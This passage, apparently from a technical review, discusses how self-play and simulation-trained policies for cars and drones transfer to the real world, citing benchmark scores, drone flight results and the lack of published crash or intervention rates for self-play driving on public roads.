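Much of this performance depends on the third stage. For a simpler version of the student, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the researchers left out the matching of internal signals, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change. Learned avoidance is of little use if the car misreads the scene. The box world also contains no debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or glare, so the student cannot have practised handling them. The teacher can also react to a pedestrian whom the student's camera cannot see, and the student cannot follow that example.

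*DriveZero* also trains a camera-based student to imitate a teacher that learned from lists of objects. The student scored 46.6 in HUGSIM without having trained there. The higher score is not evidence for self-play, because the usual teacher in *DriveZero* learned among rule-based and recorded traffic.

### What has worked outside a simulator

Drones are the most convincing example of moving from simulation to the real world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who worked entirely in simulation, say that self-play drivers will need transfer techniques before anyone can claim that they work in the physical world. Their examples of transfer are Swift, a 2023 drone-racing system that flew at the level of human champions, and a four-legged robot from 2020 that walked over difficult ground.

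*SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further than Swift by using a single learned system to turn simplified camera images directly into motor commands. During training in simulation, the system also learned to estimate facts about the drone that it could not observe directly. On a real drone, it flew an inverted loop and other tight manoeuvres at up to 21 m/s and 6 g, even though the software that identified gates in its images performed poorly. It also detected when a draining battery limited the motors and adjusted its path. Adapting to each machine in this way is an alternative to controlling all of them as cautiously as the least capable one requires.

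Some real flights test only part of the gap between simulation and the real world. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), a real drone flew a figure-of-eight course while its policy received images from a simulator. The drone's path closely resembled the simulated one, which is good evidence that the policy transferred to real physics, but the flight didn't test whether the policy could interpret real camera images.

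A racing drone also flies a known course with hardly any traffic, so these successes are little evidence that an agent can avoid other road users. The evidence is weaker for machines that share space with people, and SEA-Nav's walking robot still collided in some of its real-world trials.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation have driven real full-sized cars, but not often. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes such deployment without further training as very limited, at least for systems built on large pretrained models. It attributes this to policies that often rely on a perfect overhead view only a simulator can provide, and to commands that suit the simulated car's controls. *Sim2Real-AD* runs its own CARLA-trained policy on a full-sized vehicle by translating the observations and the commands. Neither this policy nor the one for the car that followed a virtual car was trained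 by self-play.

*DriveZero* is the clearest case of self-play on real roads. Its developers at Xiaomi found little benefit from self-play on nuPlan, but they use it for the version that drives real cars because rule-based and recorded traffic does not respond to a car as people do. They also trained this version with domain randomisation and ran it on a small fleet in real traffic, but they report no crash or intervention figures for the deployment. Driving in Tartu is still a longer-term goal for Sisask and colleagues.

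As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a crash or intervention rate on public roads for any policy trained by self-play. A small fleet of ten cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need almost three and a half years without a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it crashes less often than the American average for police-reported crashes. Safety drivers intervene much more often than cars crash, so a few months of driving could give a useful intervention rate, provided that the developers also stated when their drivers were supposed to step in.
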